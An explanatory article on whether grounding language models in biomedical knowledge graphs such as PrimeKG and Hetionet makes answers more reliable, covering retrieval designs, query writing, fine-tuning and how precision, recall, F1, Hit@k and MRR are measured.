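# Does grounding a language model in a biomedical knowledge graph make its answers more reliable, and how is the gain measured?

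## What a biomedical knowledge graph is and why it is joined to a language model

A biomedical knowledge graph stores facts about drugs, genes, diseases and related things as named relations between them. Research groups build these graphs to combine findings from dozens of separate databases, often hoping to find new uses for existing drugs. In recent years many groups have also connected the graphs to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These systems look up facts in the graph and give them to the language model, which uses them to write an answer. Developers expect this to make the answers more reliable, and many report better scores than the language model gets alone.

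### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly computes which token is likely to come next. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores (Clemedtson and Shi, 2025, *GraphRAFT*).

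Suppose the text so far is "The first-choice drug for strongyloidiasis is" (strongyloidiasis is a parasitic worm infection). For simplicity, suppose only three tokens are possible, with scores of 3 for "ivermectin", 2 for "thiabendazole" and 1 for "aspirin". Their probabilities are then 67%, 24% and 9%. A system that always picks the most likely token prints "ivermectin". A system that picks tokens at random according to these probabilities, as many chat products do, prints "thiabendazole" about one time in four.

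The scores depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers run the model over enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. If many of those texts pair strongyloidiasis with ivermectin, the trained model gives "ivermectin" a high score after sentences like the one above. The model has no separate entry for the fact and no record of which text it came from. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedicine*, call knowledge stored this way "parametric" and point out that the weights stay fixed once training ends, so they don't reflect newer findings and treatment guidelines.

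The same arithmetic explains how a model can state false things fluently. "Thiabendazole" fits the sentence just as well as "ivermectin" does, and no step in the computation checks the finished sentence against the facts. The likeliest continuation is usually true when the training texts were plentiful and agreed with one another, but the model writes just as smoothly when they were few, old or contradictory. Researchers call a plausible but factually wrong answer a hallucination. *Fact Finder* (Steinigen, Teucher and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and the drug company Bayer, also describes a less conspicuous fault, in which the answer names a few of the right items and leaves out the rest. One of its example questions asks which epilepsy drugs patients with hypertension should not use, and an omission there could do as much harm as an invented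 name.

### Nodes, edges and triples

The things in a knowledge graph are its nodes, and the relations between them are its edges. One fact, made up of a thing, a relation and another thing, is a triple. Clemedtson and Shi print a worked example for the question "What drugs target the CYP3A4 enzyme and are used to treat strongyloidiasis?" The facts that their system retrieves from the graph come down to three triples:

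- ivermectin, enzyme, CYP3A4
- ivermectin, indication, strongyloidiasis
- thiabendazole, indication, strongyloidiasis

CYP3A4 is a liver enzyme that breaks down many drugs, and an "indication" is a condition that a drug treats. To answer the question, a program can start at the strongyloidiasis node, follow the indication edges to ivermectin and thiabendazole, and keep whichever drug also has an enzyme edge to CYP3A4. Only ivermectin does, and the program can print the path it followed (CYP3A4 to ivermectin to strongyloidiasis) next to the answer. Thiabendazole is excluded because these facts include no such edge for it. That doesn't show that CYP3A4 has no effect on thiabendazole, since it may be that nobody recorded the fact.

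Merck's prescribing information, *STROMECTOL (IVERMECTIN)*, revised in September 2024, supports both ivermectin triples. According to Merck, CYP3A4 is the main enzyme that breaks ivermectin down, and the drug treats strongyloidiasis of the intestine. But a triple has only three short fields, so it leaves out that the approved use does not cover infections that have spread beyond the intestine, and that a single dose cured between 64% and 100% of patients across the trials.

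The question uses the verb "target" inaccurately for an edge that the graph correctly names "enzyme". A drug's target usually means the molecule through which it works, and ivermectin works on chloride channels in the worm's nerve and muscle cells. A model with good pharmacology in its weights might therefore reject the expected answer.

### PrimeKG and Hetionet

Clemedtson and Shi took their triples from PrimeKG, the Precision Medicine Knowledge Graph, which much of the research in this field uses. Chandak, Huang and Zitnik built it by merging 20 databases and vocabularies (*Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine*, 2023). The sources include DrugBank and Drug Central for drugs, DisGeNET for links between genes and diseases, and Bgee for the tissues in which genes are active. Marinka Zitnik's laboratory at Harvard Medical School maintains the project page.

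The sources differ in what they count as one disease, so merging them took more than copying. For autism alone, the MONDO disease vocabulary has 37 entries, the Unified Medical Language System 192 and the rare-disease database Orphanet 6. Chandak and colleagues mapped everything to MONDO, then grouped entries with nearly identical names using name matching, a language model that measures how similar two names are, and manual approval. This grouping reduced 22,205 disease entries to 17,080 nodes, so a question about a numbered subtype of a disease may lead to a node that covers several subtypes.

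Hetionet is older and smaller. A team centred on the University of California, San Francisco, built it from 29 public sources to predict which existing drugs might treat which diseases (Himmelstein, Lizee and colleagues, 2017, *Systematic integration of biomedical knowledge prioritizes drugs for repurposing*).

| | PrimeKG | Hetionet |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | 20 | 29 |
| Nodes | 129,375 of 10 types | 47,031 of 11 types |
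| Edges, each counted once | 4,050,249 of 30 types | 2,250,197 of 24 types |
| Diseases | 17,080 | 137 |
| Drugs | 7,957 | 1,552 |
| Genes (PrimeKG merges them with proteins) | 27,671 | 20,945 |
| Edges that link a drug to a disease it treats | 9,388 | 755 |

Some papers give PrimeKG's size as 8 million edges and others as 4 million. They mean the same graph. The released file stores every edge in both directions, which makes 8,100,498 rows, and Chandak and colleagues use the doubled figure when they break the edges down by type. (The 9,388 in the table is half of their 18,776.)

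Neither total is a good guide to what a graph contains on a given kind of question. About 70% of PrimeKG's edges record that a gene is active in some tissue or that two drugs interact. Indication edges, which link drugs to the diseases they treat, make up 0.2%. PrimeKG also has edges for contraindications, where a drug could do harm, and for off-label use, meaning use outside a drug's official approval. Hetionet has 755 "treats" edges for drugs that alter the disease itself, and 390 edges in a separate "palliates" relation. Because "treats" in Hetionet is not quite the same as "indication" in PrimeKG, a test built on Hetionet may need adapting before it is used with PrimeKG.

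PrimeKG's data stop in June 2021. To measure how quickly such a graph goes out of date, Radwan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PrimeKG-CL*, rebuilt it as of July 2023 from nine databases they could query freely. Counting each edge in both directions, they found 5.83 million new edges, while 889,000 of the original edges, about 11%, had disappeared. Licence restrictions kept them from querying DrugBank and Drug Central again, so their figures don't show how much the links between drugs and diseases, which many tests cover, have changed.

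Zitnik's laboratory has since produced a larger graph, OptimusKG, with 190,939 nodes and 21.8 million edges. In the paper describing it, *Unifying biomedical knowledge in a modern multimodal graph*, Vittor, Noori and colleagues (2026) complain that even widely used graphs are often released as single snapshots, and that most lack provenance, a record of where each fact came from.

### Grounding, and the models involved

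Grounding a language model means giving it facts from an outside source to answer from. For the strongyloidiasis question, a grounded system puts the retrieved triples in the model's input next to the question, often with an instruction to use only those facts. Fact Finder, which Steinigen and colleagues built on PrimeKG, includes such an instruction. The model's weights don't change, but the added text changes the scores for the next token and makes "ivermectin" more likely in this one answer. Systems differ widely in retrieval, the step that selects the facts.

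A prompted model is a language model that a developer uses as released and steers only through its input text. Fact Finder prompts OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. A fine-tuned model has been trained further on examples of the task, which changes its weights. Clemedtson and Shi fine-tune two models, one that writes queries for the graph database and another that picks the answers out of the retrieved facts. Training on questions drawn from a graph can store some of the graph's facts in the weights, so a reported gain may come as much from the training as from the facts supplied with each question.

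A graph neural network (GNN) works directly on the graph and produces no text. It represents each node as a list of numbers and updates each list, in rounds, by combining it with the lists of the node's neighbours. After one round, ivermectin's list reflects CYP3A4 and strongyloidiasis. After two, it also reflects thiabendazole, which shares a neighbour with ivermectin. Developers train the network so that the final lists are useful for a task, such as scoring how likely a given drug is to treat a given disease. GNNs are used in this field both as alternatives to language models and as parts of the systems that select facts for them.

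The main reason to expect grounding to help is the source of the facts. Specialists have curated many of the databases behind these graphs, a reader can check a triple against its source, and a maintainer can add or correct an edge without retraining the model. A graph can also hold facts that no public text contains, and Steinigen and colleagues mention a company's own laboratory experiments and licensed datasets. The main reason for doubt is that the model may already have learned these facts in training. PrimeKG and Hetionet draw heavily on public databases and published research, and developers train language models on much of the same material. Clemedtson and Shi passed over several popular question sets partly because they draw on general knowledge close to Wikipedia's, which language models have seen in training. Supplying facts that the model would have produced anyway can still help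 a reader check its answers, but it will not make them right more often.

### What "more reliable" can mean

A claim that grounding makes answers more reliable can mean that the answers are right more often, that the system gives the same answer each time, or that a source the reader can check supports each answer. An answer can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, the US CDC's treatment page, *Clinical Care of Strongyloides*, lists ivermectin as the first-line therapy for strongyloidiasis and albendazole as the alternative, and names no other drug. If a model asked which drug to try first answers "ivermectin" from its weights, it is right but gives the reader no source to check. One that answers "thiabendazole" every time is consistent but wrong. A grounded model could even cite a source for that wrong answer, since the description of thiabendazole that Clemedtson and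 Shi's system retrieved calls it "the drug of choice for strongyloidiasis".

The evidence differs for each of these meanings. Published tests mostly measure how often the answers are right.

Checking whether a system gives the same answer each time requires a different test, with the same questions asked repeatedly and in several wordings. Always choosing the most likely token removes the deliberate randomness for a fixed input, but rewording a question still changes the token scores and, in a grounded system, can change which facts are retrieved. Steinigen and colleagues report only one figure for each set-up, which cannot show how much the answers vary.

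Developers often cite a design feature, rather than a measurement, to show that a checkable source supports an answer. Fact Finder displays the database query, the nodes it returned and a drawing of the relevant part of the graph, so users can check its answers. Steinigen and colleagues did not test whether users do check, or whether they catch errors when they do.

How far a reader can check a fact also depends on the graph. An edge in PrimeKG's released file consists of two nodes and a relation, with no publication attached, so a reader who doubts it has to go back to the original database. Hetionet's 11,571 edges between drugs and the proteins they bind list the publications behind them. OptimusKG also records its sources. Vittor and colleagues had an AI agent search the literature for evidence on a sample of its edges, and the agent found support for 70.0% of them. Most of the rest came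 from experimental and genomic data, which may be ahead of the published literature, so those edges are not necessarily wrong.

A single score sometimes also mixes the meanings. Steinigen and colleagues count an answer as correct when it includes only facts from the graph nodes the system retrieved. This measures agreement with the graph, so the thiabendazole answer would count as correct.

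## How facts from the graph are given to the model

A grounded system usually works in five steps. It finds the things named in a question, matches each name to a node in the graph, selects facts about those nodes, turns the facts into text, and has a language model write an answer from that text. Any step can fail, and it is rarely clear from a wrong answer which one did. The question "What drugs target the CYP3A4 enzyme and are used to treat strongyloidiasis?" is a useful example because reaching the right answer, ivermectin, depends on all five steps.

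### Finding the names and matching them to nodes

The names to find are "CYP3A4" and "strongyloidiasis", and many systems prompt a language model to list them. If the model lists only the disease, the system retrieves ivermectin and thiabendazole as treatments, with no fact that separates them, and the answer probably names both. Some systems would miss CYP3A4 by design. *Biomedical knowledge graph-optimized prompt generation for large language models* (Soman, Rose and colleagues, 2023) describes one, KG-RAG, whose first step looks only for diseases.

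One name can also contain another. "Strongyloidiasis of the intestine" names a disorder, and its last word, "intestine", names an anatomical structure. *Overview of BioASQ 2025* (2025), which covers a long-running competition in biomedical question answering, describes a task on such nested names.

Researchers call the matching step entity linking. Tao and Liu (2026), in *Neighborhood-Aware Dual Biomedical Entity Linking*, say it is hard because the vocabularies are very large, the names are often ambiguous, and each test collection follows its own labelling conventions. "Threadworm", for example, is ambiguous because American medical texts use it for the worm that causes strongyloidiasis, while in Britain it usually means pinworm. Because labelling conventions differ, a system can pick a defensible node and still be marked wrong.

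The simplest way to match a term in a question to the graph is to look for a node with exactly the same name, but this fails easily. Clemedtson and Shi give the example of a question about "X-linked ichthyosis", a skin disease that PrimeKG lists as "X-linked ichthyosis syndrome". A difference in capitalization can also prevent a match, since PrimeKG's node is "strongyloidiasis" and an exact search for "Strongyloidiasis" finds nothing. Fact Finder, the Fraunhofer and Bayer system, therefore converts both the graph and the queries to lowercase. It also replaces synonyms with the graph's preferred terms ("alcohol" becomes "ethanol") and looks up further synonyms in Wikidata.

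Other systems match names by meaning. A text-embedding model turns each name into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that names with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Similarity is usually measured by the cosine, cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. KG-RAG precomputes a vector for every disease in its graph and picks the disease whose vector is nearest to that of the name in the question. Soman and colleagues report that this found the right disease node 99.7% of the time. When KG-RAG finds no disease in the question, it takes the five diseases nearest to the question as a whole.

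Unless the developer sets a minimum similarity, a vector search returns the nearest match even when the graph doesn't contain the right one. Hetionet has only 137 diseases, so for most disease names the nearest node is a different disease. An exact search for one of those names would return nothing, while a vector search without a minimum supplies the model with facts about the wrong disease.

A language model can also supply the node's identifier from memory, but this works badly. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (2025) splits the matching of medical terms into five steps and describes the last, attaching the identifier, as especially prone to failure. *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (Bai, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports an extreme case. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna was asked to answer from memory the 2,801 biomedical questions in STaRK, a test set whose biomedical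 part uses PrimeKG. It got 20.9% right when it could reply with names, but only one question right when it had to give the test's own node numbers.

### Ranking a node's facts by similarity to the question

Once the system has found the relevant nodes, it needs to choose among their facts. KG-RAG uses SPOKE, a graph of 42 million nodes and 160 million edges from the University of California, San Francisco. It fetches every triple attached to the disease node, rewrites each as a short sentence, and compares the sentence's vector with the question's. It keeps a sentence only if its similarity to the question is at least 0.5 and in the top quarter for that disease. Soman and colleagues limited the number of facts to 150 in most of their tests.

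This design needs no query language, can handle oddly worded questions and keeps the input short. It is weaker on questions that ask for a complete list or combine several conditions. If more than a quarter of a disease's facts are about drugs that treat it, the cut-off has to drop some of those drugs. The strongyloidiasis question is also difficult because the fact that CYP3A4 breaks down ivermectin is not attached to the disease node. A system could fetch CYP3A4's facts as well, but there are many of them. Clemedtson and Shi print a database log that lists 1,932 matches for CYP3A4's enzyme edges, or 966 drugs, since PrimeKG's file stores every edge twice. The 966 sentences would differ only in the name of the drug, and the question doesn't name one, so similarity gives little reason to rank ivermectin's sentence above the rest.

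Soman and colleagues compared KG-RAG with a ready-made tool from LangChain, a software library for building on language models. The tool gives the model a description of the whole graph and has it write a database query. On 100 questions, KG-RAG retrieved the right facts for 97% and the LangChain tool for 75%. When the researchers changed the entity names in the questions to lowercase, the LangChain tool fell to 0% and KG-RAG stayed at 97%.

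So the 0% comes from an exact comparison of spellings, a problem that Fact Finder's conversion to lowercase would have fixed. It is weak evidence of how well language models write queries. The questions also suited KG-RAG, because Soman and colleagues built all of them from disease–gene links, which are one step from the disease node. The saving in text is a more reliable result. KG-RAG used an average of 3,693 tokens per question and the query writer used 8,006, mostly because the description of the graph is so long.

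### Having the model write a database query

A graph database stores nodes and edges and answers queries written in a formal language. The two main languages are Cypher and SPARQL. A Cypher query draws the pattern to look for, with nodes in round brackets and edges in square ones:

```
MATCH (g:GeneOrProtein {name: "CYP3A4"})-[:ENZYME]-(d:Drug)
      -[:INDICATION]-(s:Disease {name: "strongyloidiasis"})
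RETURN DISTINCT d.name
```

The database finds every drug that has an enzyme edge to CYP3A4 and an indication edge to strongyloidiasis, and returns the drugs' names. SPARQL works on graphs stored purely as triples, in which each thing has an identifier that looks like a web address. A query consists of triples with gaps in them (here in abbreviated form):

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?drug WHERE {
  ?drug :enzyme :CYP3A4 .
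  ?drug :indication :strongyloidiasis .
}
```

The database returns every value of `?drug` that satisfies both lines. Queries can also count, compare and exclude results. One of Fact Finder's test questions is which medications have more off-label uses than approved ones, and ranking sentences by similarity cannot answer it.

Some query errors are easier to notice than others. If a query breaks the rules of the query language, the database returns an error and the system can ask the model to try again. If it uses the wrong edge, it may run and return nothing, which a user could read as "no such drug exists". This mistake is likely with the strongyloidiasis question, because it says "target" and PrimeKG has a separate relation of that name. If the model omits the enzyme condition, the query runs and returns thiabendazole along with ivermectin.

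Pusch and Conrad (2024), in *Combining LLMs and Knowledge Graphs to Reduce Hallucinations in Question Answering*, put a query checker between the model and the database. Their example is a faulty query for drugs contraindicated in multiple sclerosis. It labels multiple sclerosis as a pathway, points the contraindication edge the wrong way, and returns whole drug records instead of names. The checker corrects all three errors by fixed rules, using the graph's schema (its list of node and edge types and how they connect).

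With the checker in place, Pusch and Conrad tried 21 models on 50 questions about the part of PrimeKG around multiple sclerosis. GPT-4 Turbo got 47 right, or 94%, though with so few questions the 95% confidence interval is about 84% to 98%. GPT-4o got 40, and the best open model, Llama 3 70B, got 23. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score from 47 to 42 but raised Llama's from 23 to 35, and a prompt tailored to Llama raised its score to 37. GPT-4o would have scored almost nothing without the checker, because it kept returning whole records.

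The 94% score measures queries, not finished answers. Pusch and Conrad wrote the questions from paths they had already found in the graph, and their system relies on exact spelling, so the test mostly leaves out the problem of matching names to nodes. They recommend adding a similarity search for names.

The questions for Fact Finder were harder. Steinigen and colleagues wrote 69 pairs of questions and correct queries by hand, many of which involve several steps, counting or a yes-or-no answer. They ran each model's query and compared the nodes it returned with those from the correct query. GPT-4o did best, with a precision of 77.5% (the share of returned nodes that were right) and a recall of 77.8% (the share of right nodes that it returned). Replacing names with the graph's preferred terms and telling the model each one's type raised GPT-4 Turbo's precision from 65.3% to 73.6%. This did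 not help GPT-4o, which Steinigen and colleagues traced to the fact that PrimeKG merges genes with proteins, making the added labels misleading.

Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that the difficulty of writing queries depends heavily on the graph and the questions. *SPARQL-LLM* (Smeros, Emonet and colleagues, 2026) gives the model similar example queries and the relevant part of the schema, then checks its query and returns any errors for it to fix. On questions for UniProt, a large protein database, the system reached an F1 score of 0.414 (F1 combines precision and recall in one number from 0 to 1). In a 2026 competition, it scored 0.72 on English questions about general knowledge and 0.85 on those about a company's graph. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the competition entry used GPT-5.2 and the UniProt test used older models. But the queries for the biological databases were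 also much more complex, and some contained ten times as many triple patterns. In tests on the competition's 2025 questions, removing the example queries lowered performance the most, followed by removing the schema's classes and then the checker.

*KG2Cypher* (2026) reports that, on a company's graph, prompted models wrote queries that ran but were almost never correct. Even with the right candidates supplied, only 47.7% of the queries matched the reference exactly, although F1 on the results was 0.71. Part of that gap comes from the scoring. Cazzaro, Lennon and Quattoni (2026), in *Achieving Precise Text-To-Cypher Via Grounded Knowledge Graph Data Generation*, note that reference queries often return more than the question asks for, such as a machine's type as well as its ID. Under exact scoring, a model that returns only the ID gets no credit. Some reference queries are also wrong, and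 Smeros and colleagues found 11 of these while analysing their errors on 100 general-knowledge questions.

Some developers limit the model's role in writing the query. In ChatDRex, a drug-repurposing assistant, the model only splits the question into parts and labels the type of each, and ordinary code then assembles the Cypher query (Süwer, Bagemihl and colleagues, 2025, *Conversational No-code, Multi-agentic Disease Module Identification and Drug Repurposing Prediction with ChatDRex*). If the query keeps failing, the system retrieves related facts without one. Clemedtson and Shi let the model write the query but set the probability of a token to zero if it cannot lead to a valid query on that graph. For instance, the model cannot close the quotation mark after "X-linked ichthyosis" and has to continue with "syndrome". This guarantees that the query runs and uses names that exist in the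 graph, but not that it matches the user's question.

Bai and colleagues go the other way and give the model more freedom. Their agent, a language model that acts in many rounds and sees the result of each, gets the whole graph as plain files and writes its own Python programs to search them. To see what the freedom was worth, they ran GPT-6-Luna on 280 of the PrimeKG questions with different kinds of access:

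| What the agent could use | First answer right |
|---|---|
| Graph files and Python, over many rounds | 69.6% |
| Ready-made graph tools, called from Python | 67.1% |
| Ready-made graph tools | 66.4% |
| Graph files and a single Python program | 63.9% |
| Graph files and text search, no Python | 62.9% |
| Node files and Python, no edges | 40.0% |

Removing the edges lowered the score by almost 30 points, so the agent was relying on the graph's relations and not just on the text attached to its nodes. The scores with files and with ready-made tools differed by only 3.2 points, or nine questions. With one run of each version, a difference that small could easily be chance. Bai and colleagues did not test an agent that writes Cypher or SPARQL queries under the same conditions.

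### Paths between two entities

When a question names two things, a system can search the graph for paths that connect them. The shortest path between CYP3A4 and strongyloidiasis has two steps and runs through ivermectin, which gives both the answer and the evidence for it. K-Paths, a system for predicting links between drugs and diseases, selects its facts this way. The model doesn't have to write a query, and a reader can follow each step.

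There are usually too many paths to give the model all of them. The average PrimeKG node has about 63 edges, so roughly 3,900 two-step paths and 250,000 three-step paths lead out of it. Some nodes, like CYP3A4, have far more edges, and many of the paths through them show only that the same enzyme breaks down two drugs. A system therefore has to rank or filter the paths, and it may discard the useful one. Path search also needs two ends, but one of Fact Finder's simpler questions, "Which drugs have pterygium as a side effect?", names only pterygium, a growth on the surface of the eye.

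Some systems have the language model guide the search instead. Think-on-Graph starts from the entities in the question and asks the model at each step which edges to follow. Reasoning on Graphs has the model propose types of path, then searches the graph for paths of those types. Bai and colleagues list published scores for both systems, using GPT-4, on the biomedical STaRK questions. Think-on-Graph ranked a correct answer first for 13.2% of questions, Reasoning on Graphs for 22.7%, and a plain keyword search for 12.8%. Both systems were designed for other graphs and ran on an older model, so the scores are weak evidence against the approach in general, but they do show that success on general-knowledge graphs may not carry over to PrimeKG.

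### A pruned subgraph and a GNN

He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *G-Retriever*, select a small connected piece of the graph and give it to the model in two forms, as text and as numbers. The system first finds the k nodes and the k edges whose text is most similar to the question. The most similar node gets a prize of k, the next k − 1, and so on down to 1, and all other nodes get nothing. Edges receive prizes in the same way. The system then looks for the connected subgraph with the highest value of

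total prizes − (number of edges × cost per edge).

Mathematicians call this the prize-collecting Steiner tree problem. For example, with the three triples about strongyloidiasis and k set to 3, strongyloidiasis might get 3 points, CYP3A4 2 and thiabendazole 1. Ivermectin gets none because it isn't in the question. For simplicity, this example ignores the prizes for edges. If each edge subtracts 0.5 points, strongyloidiasis and thiabendazole together are worth 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. All four nodes with their three edges are worth 6 − 1.5 = 4.5, so the larger piece is chosen. It includes ivermectin, despite its having no prize, because only ivermectin connects CYP3A4 to the rest. If each edge subtracts 2 points, the best choice is strongyloidiasis by itself, which leaves out the answer. The developer has to choose the penalty per edge.

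A GNN then encodes the selected piece as a single vector. A small additional network converts this vector into the form the language model uses internally for tokens, and the model receives it as if it were an extra token, alongside the written list of nodes and edges. Training adjusts the GNN and the small network while the language model's weights stay fixed.

G-Retriever's developers tested it with Llama 2 7B on common-sense arguments, descriptions of images, and WebQSP, a set of general-knowledge questions. None of the tests was biomedical. On WebQSP, pruning cut the average graph from 100,627 tokens to 610. The first answer was right for 70.5% of the questions with the full system, 63.8% without the pruning, 57.0% without the written version of the graph, and 54.6% without the GNN. The developers also read 100 answers to questions about images and checked whether the nodes and edges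 cited were in the graph. All of them were in 62% of G-Retriever's answers, against 8% for a baseline that gave the model only a vector.

The connected subgraph suits questions like the one about CYP3A4, which don't name the node that matters. But nobody can read the vector to check what it contributed. A developer also has to train the GNN for a particular language model and needs access to that model's internals, which rules out models available only through a company's interface.

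### Letting the model draft and the graph check

The designs so far retrieve first and answer afterwards. *KGARevion*, from Zitnik Lab, the Harvard group behind PrimeKG, instead starts with potentially relevant triples that the language model generates from its own weights. A second version of the model, fine-tuned to classify triples as true or false, then checks them using vectors that describe each triple's place in the graph. The system revises the triples that fail and answers from those that pass.

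For the strongyloidiasis question, the model might draft the triples "ivermectin, indication, strongyloidiasis" and "thiabendazole, enzyme, CYP3A4". If the check works, it rejects the second triple, and thiabendazole is removed.

The argument for this order is that graphs are incomplete. Two proteins may have closely related roles without any edge between them, and a system that only follows edges will never connect them. A trained judge can accept a plausible triple that the graph lacks. It can also accept a false one, so passing the check is weaker evidence than finding the triple in the graph. The system can also check only the triples the model drafts. If the model has never learned that ivermectin treats strongyloidiasis, it may not draft that triple.

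The Zitnik Lab reports that KGARevion was over 5.2% more accurate than 15 other models on existing medical question sets, and 10.4% more accurate on three new sets the lab made. The model that does the checking is fine-tuned on the graph, so these gains reflect that extra training as well as the checking step.

### From triples to text, and from text to an answer

The selected facts usually reach the model as text. KG-RAG converts triples to text with a simple rule. For example, the triple linking hypertension to the gene VHL becomes "Disease hypertension associates Gene VHL". KG-RAG also adds the source of each fact and can add statistical evidence such as p-values. G-Retriever writes two lists, one of nodes and one of edges. Clemedtson and Shi give the model the matched patterns and each drug's written description.

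An accurate conversion can still mislead the model. The word "associates" doesn't indicate whether the gene raises or lowers the risk of hypertension. In the strongyloidiasis example, the patterns show that only ivermectin meets both conditions, but thiabendazole is described as the drug of choice. A model that gives more weight to the prose than to the patterns will pick the wrong drug, even though every earlier step worked.

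Steinigen and colleagues tested this last step separately, using a language model as a judge. They found that 89.1% of the answers written from the graph's results contained only facts from those results, and 80.4% contained all of them, so about one answer in five left something out after retrieval. The judge also rated Fact Finder's answers more correct than those of a model without the graph in 94.1% of cases. That comparison favoured Fact Finder because correct meant agreeing with the graph. The first two percentages fit a set of 46 questions and the third a set of 51, not the full 69.

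The same researchers tested complete retrieval failure by running an unsuitable query for every question. GPT-4o declined to answer 65 of the 69 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo declined 63. This is reassuring for results unrelated to the question. Results that look relevant but miss part of the question, such as a list of strongyloidiasis drugs not filtered by the enzyme condition, are probably much harder for a model to reject.

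### What fine-tuning can teach

Fine-tuning can teach a model to write the query, to pick answers from the retrieved facts, or to do the task itself.

Examples for training a model to write graph queries are scarce because few people can write correct queries for a given graph. Cazzaro and colleagues generate examples with a program that draws a random pattern fitting the schema, fills it with real values from the graph, and produces both a query and a clumsy English sentence with the same meaning. A language model rewrites the sentence as a natural question, and another pass discards rewrites that changed the meaning. They used the resulting pairs of questions and queries to train models with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, small enough for a hospital or company to run on its own machines, and report that these can compete with much larger commercial models.

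Clemedtson and Shi take questions with known answers and search for a query that returns each answer. For the strongyloidiasis question, a query for everything indicated for the disease returns ivermectin and thiabendazole, while the two-ended query returns ivermectin alone. Their program chooses the second as a training example because it finds the answer with fewer extra nodes. Sometimes a query returns the right answer by luck, and the model then learns the wrong pattern.

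Their other fine-tuned model learns the second skill, picking answers. It is trained on retrieved facts that include wrong candidates like thiabendazole. Neither skill requires the model to memorise the facts, so a correction to the graph takes effect with the next query.

A model trained to do the task itself is trained on questions and answers, such as drug and disease pairs marked as treatment or not. It can score well on similar questions without retrieving anything, and it will keep giving the old answer after the graph changes. This training can also account for most of a reported gain. On WebQSP, Llama 2 7B ranked a right answer first for 41.1% of questions when prompted, 66.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 73.8% when G-Retriever was added to the fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning alone therefore produced about 25 of the 32.7 points gained.

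## What precision, recall, hit rates and other scores measure

The G-Retriever results on WebQSP show how often a system's first answer is right. A system can score well on this measure and still miss most of the right answers. Papers in this field use many different scores, and sometimes use the same name for different ones.

### Two systems and one question

Suppose a question has four drugs as its right answers. System 1 returns five drugs in this order: wrong, right, right, wrong, right. System 2 returns one drug, and it is right.

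| Measure | Formula for one question | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | right answers returned / all answers returned | 3/5 = 0.60 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| Recall | right answers returned / all right answers | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Hit@1 | 1 if the first answer is right, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hit@5 | 1 if any of the first five answers is right, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |
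| Recall@5 | right answers among the first five / all right answers | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 / position of the first right answer | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/1 = 1.00 |

Researchers usually average each score over all the questions in a test. The average of the reciprocal ranks is called the mean reciprocal rank (MRR).

System 1 scores higher on recall and F1, System 2 scores higher on precision, Hit@1 and reciprocal rank, and they score the same on Hit@5. The developer of either system could report that theirs was better by choosing which measure to use.

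Real systems can also rank differently depending on the score. *Autonomous Knowledge Graph Exploration with Adaptive Breadth-Depth Retrieval* (Polonuer, Vittor and colleagues, 2026) tests ARK, an agent that searches a graph with two simple tools, on the PrimeKG questions in STaRK, and compares it with published scores for mFAR, a retriever that needs training on each graph. ARK's first answer was right for 48.2% of the questions and mFAR's for 40.0%. But mFAR's first 20 answers contained 72.6% of the right ones on average, and ARK's contained 69.5%. ARK is the better choice for someone who will read only the first answer. If the list goes to a language model, mFAR has a small advantage, because the model can ignore a wrong entry but can't restore a missing one. *SeedER* (2026), which also works with PrimeKG, gives the same reason for judging retrieval by whether a short list contains the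 answers.

Precision doesn't change when a system misses right answers. In *Automated identification of contextually relevant biomedical entities with grounded LLMs*, GPT-4o Mini had the highest precision, 97.7%, but proposed only 21 entities per article on average, while Gemini 2.0 Flash had a precision of 93.6% and found 47.5 correct ones. Wrong answers don't lower recall, so a system that returned all 7,957 drugs in PrimeKG would have a recall of 1 on the question above, with a precision of 0.0005.

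F1 doesn't show whether precision or recall is low. A system that returns all four right drugs and four wrong ones has a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1.00, which gives it the same F1 as System 1, 0.67. For a list of drugs to avoid, it is the better system because it misses none of them.

Hit@k measures how often the top k answers include at least one right answer, so finding one scores the same as finding all of them. *Can LLMs Support Medical Knowledge Imputation?* (2025) tested whether language models could name the drugs that treat a disease. The models often named at least one right drug, but their recall was low.

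Recall@k cannot reach 1 when a question has more than k correct answers. PrimeKG links 966 drugs to CYP3A4, so even a list of 20 correct drugs would have a Recall@20 of only 0.02. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) depends only on the position of the first correct answer, and it changes most near the top of the list. Moving that answer from second place to first adds 0.5 to the question's reciprocal rank, while moving it from twentieth to tenth adds 0.05.

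### Averages over questions, answers and classes

Macro-averaged F1, or macro F1, is the plain average of several F1 scores:

macro F1 = (F1 of item 1 + F1 of item 2 + … + F1 of item n) / n

In question answering, Macro-F1 is usually an average over questions. Sarabadani, Rahsepar Fard and Jeirani (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, calculate F1 for each question and then average the scores. *Memory-augmented Query Reconstruction for LLM-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) does the same. *LLM-based Discriminative Reasoning for Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2024) also reports a Macro-F1, but it averages precision and recall over the questions first and then combines the two averages into one F1.

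Averaging the F1 scores of individual questions can give a very different result from calculating F1 from average precision and average recall. Suppose a system returns one of four right drugs for one question (precision 1.00, recall 0.25), and all four right drugs along with twelve wrong ones for another (precision 0.25, recall 1.00). Each question has an F1 of 0.40, so the average F1 is 0.40. Average precision and average recall are both 0.625, so the F1 calculated from them is 0.625.

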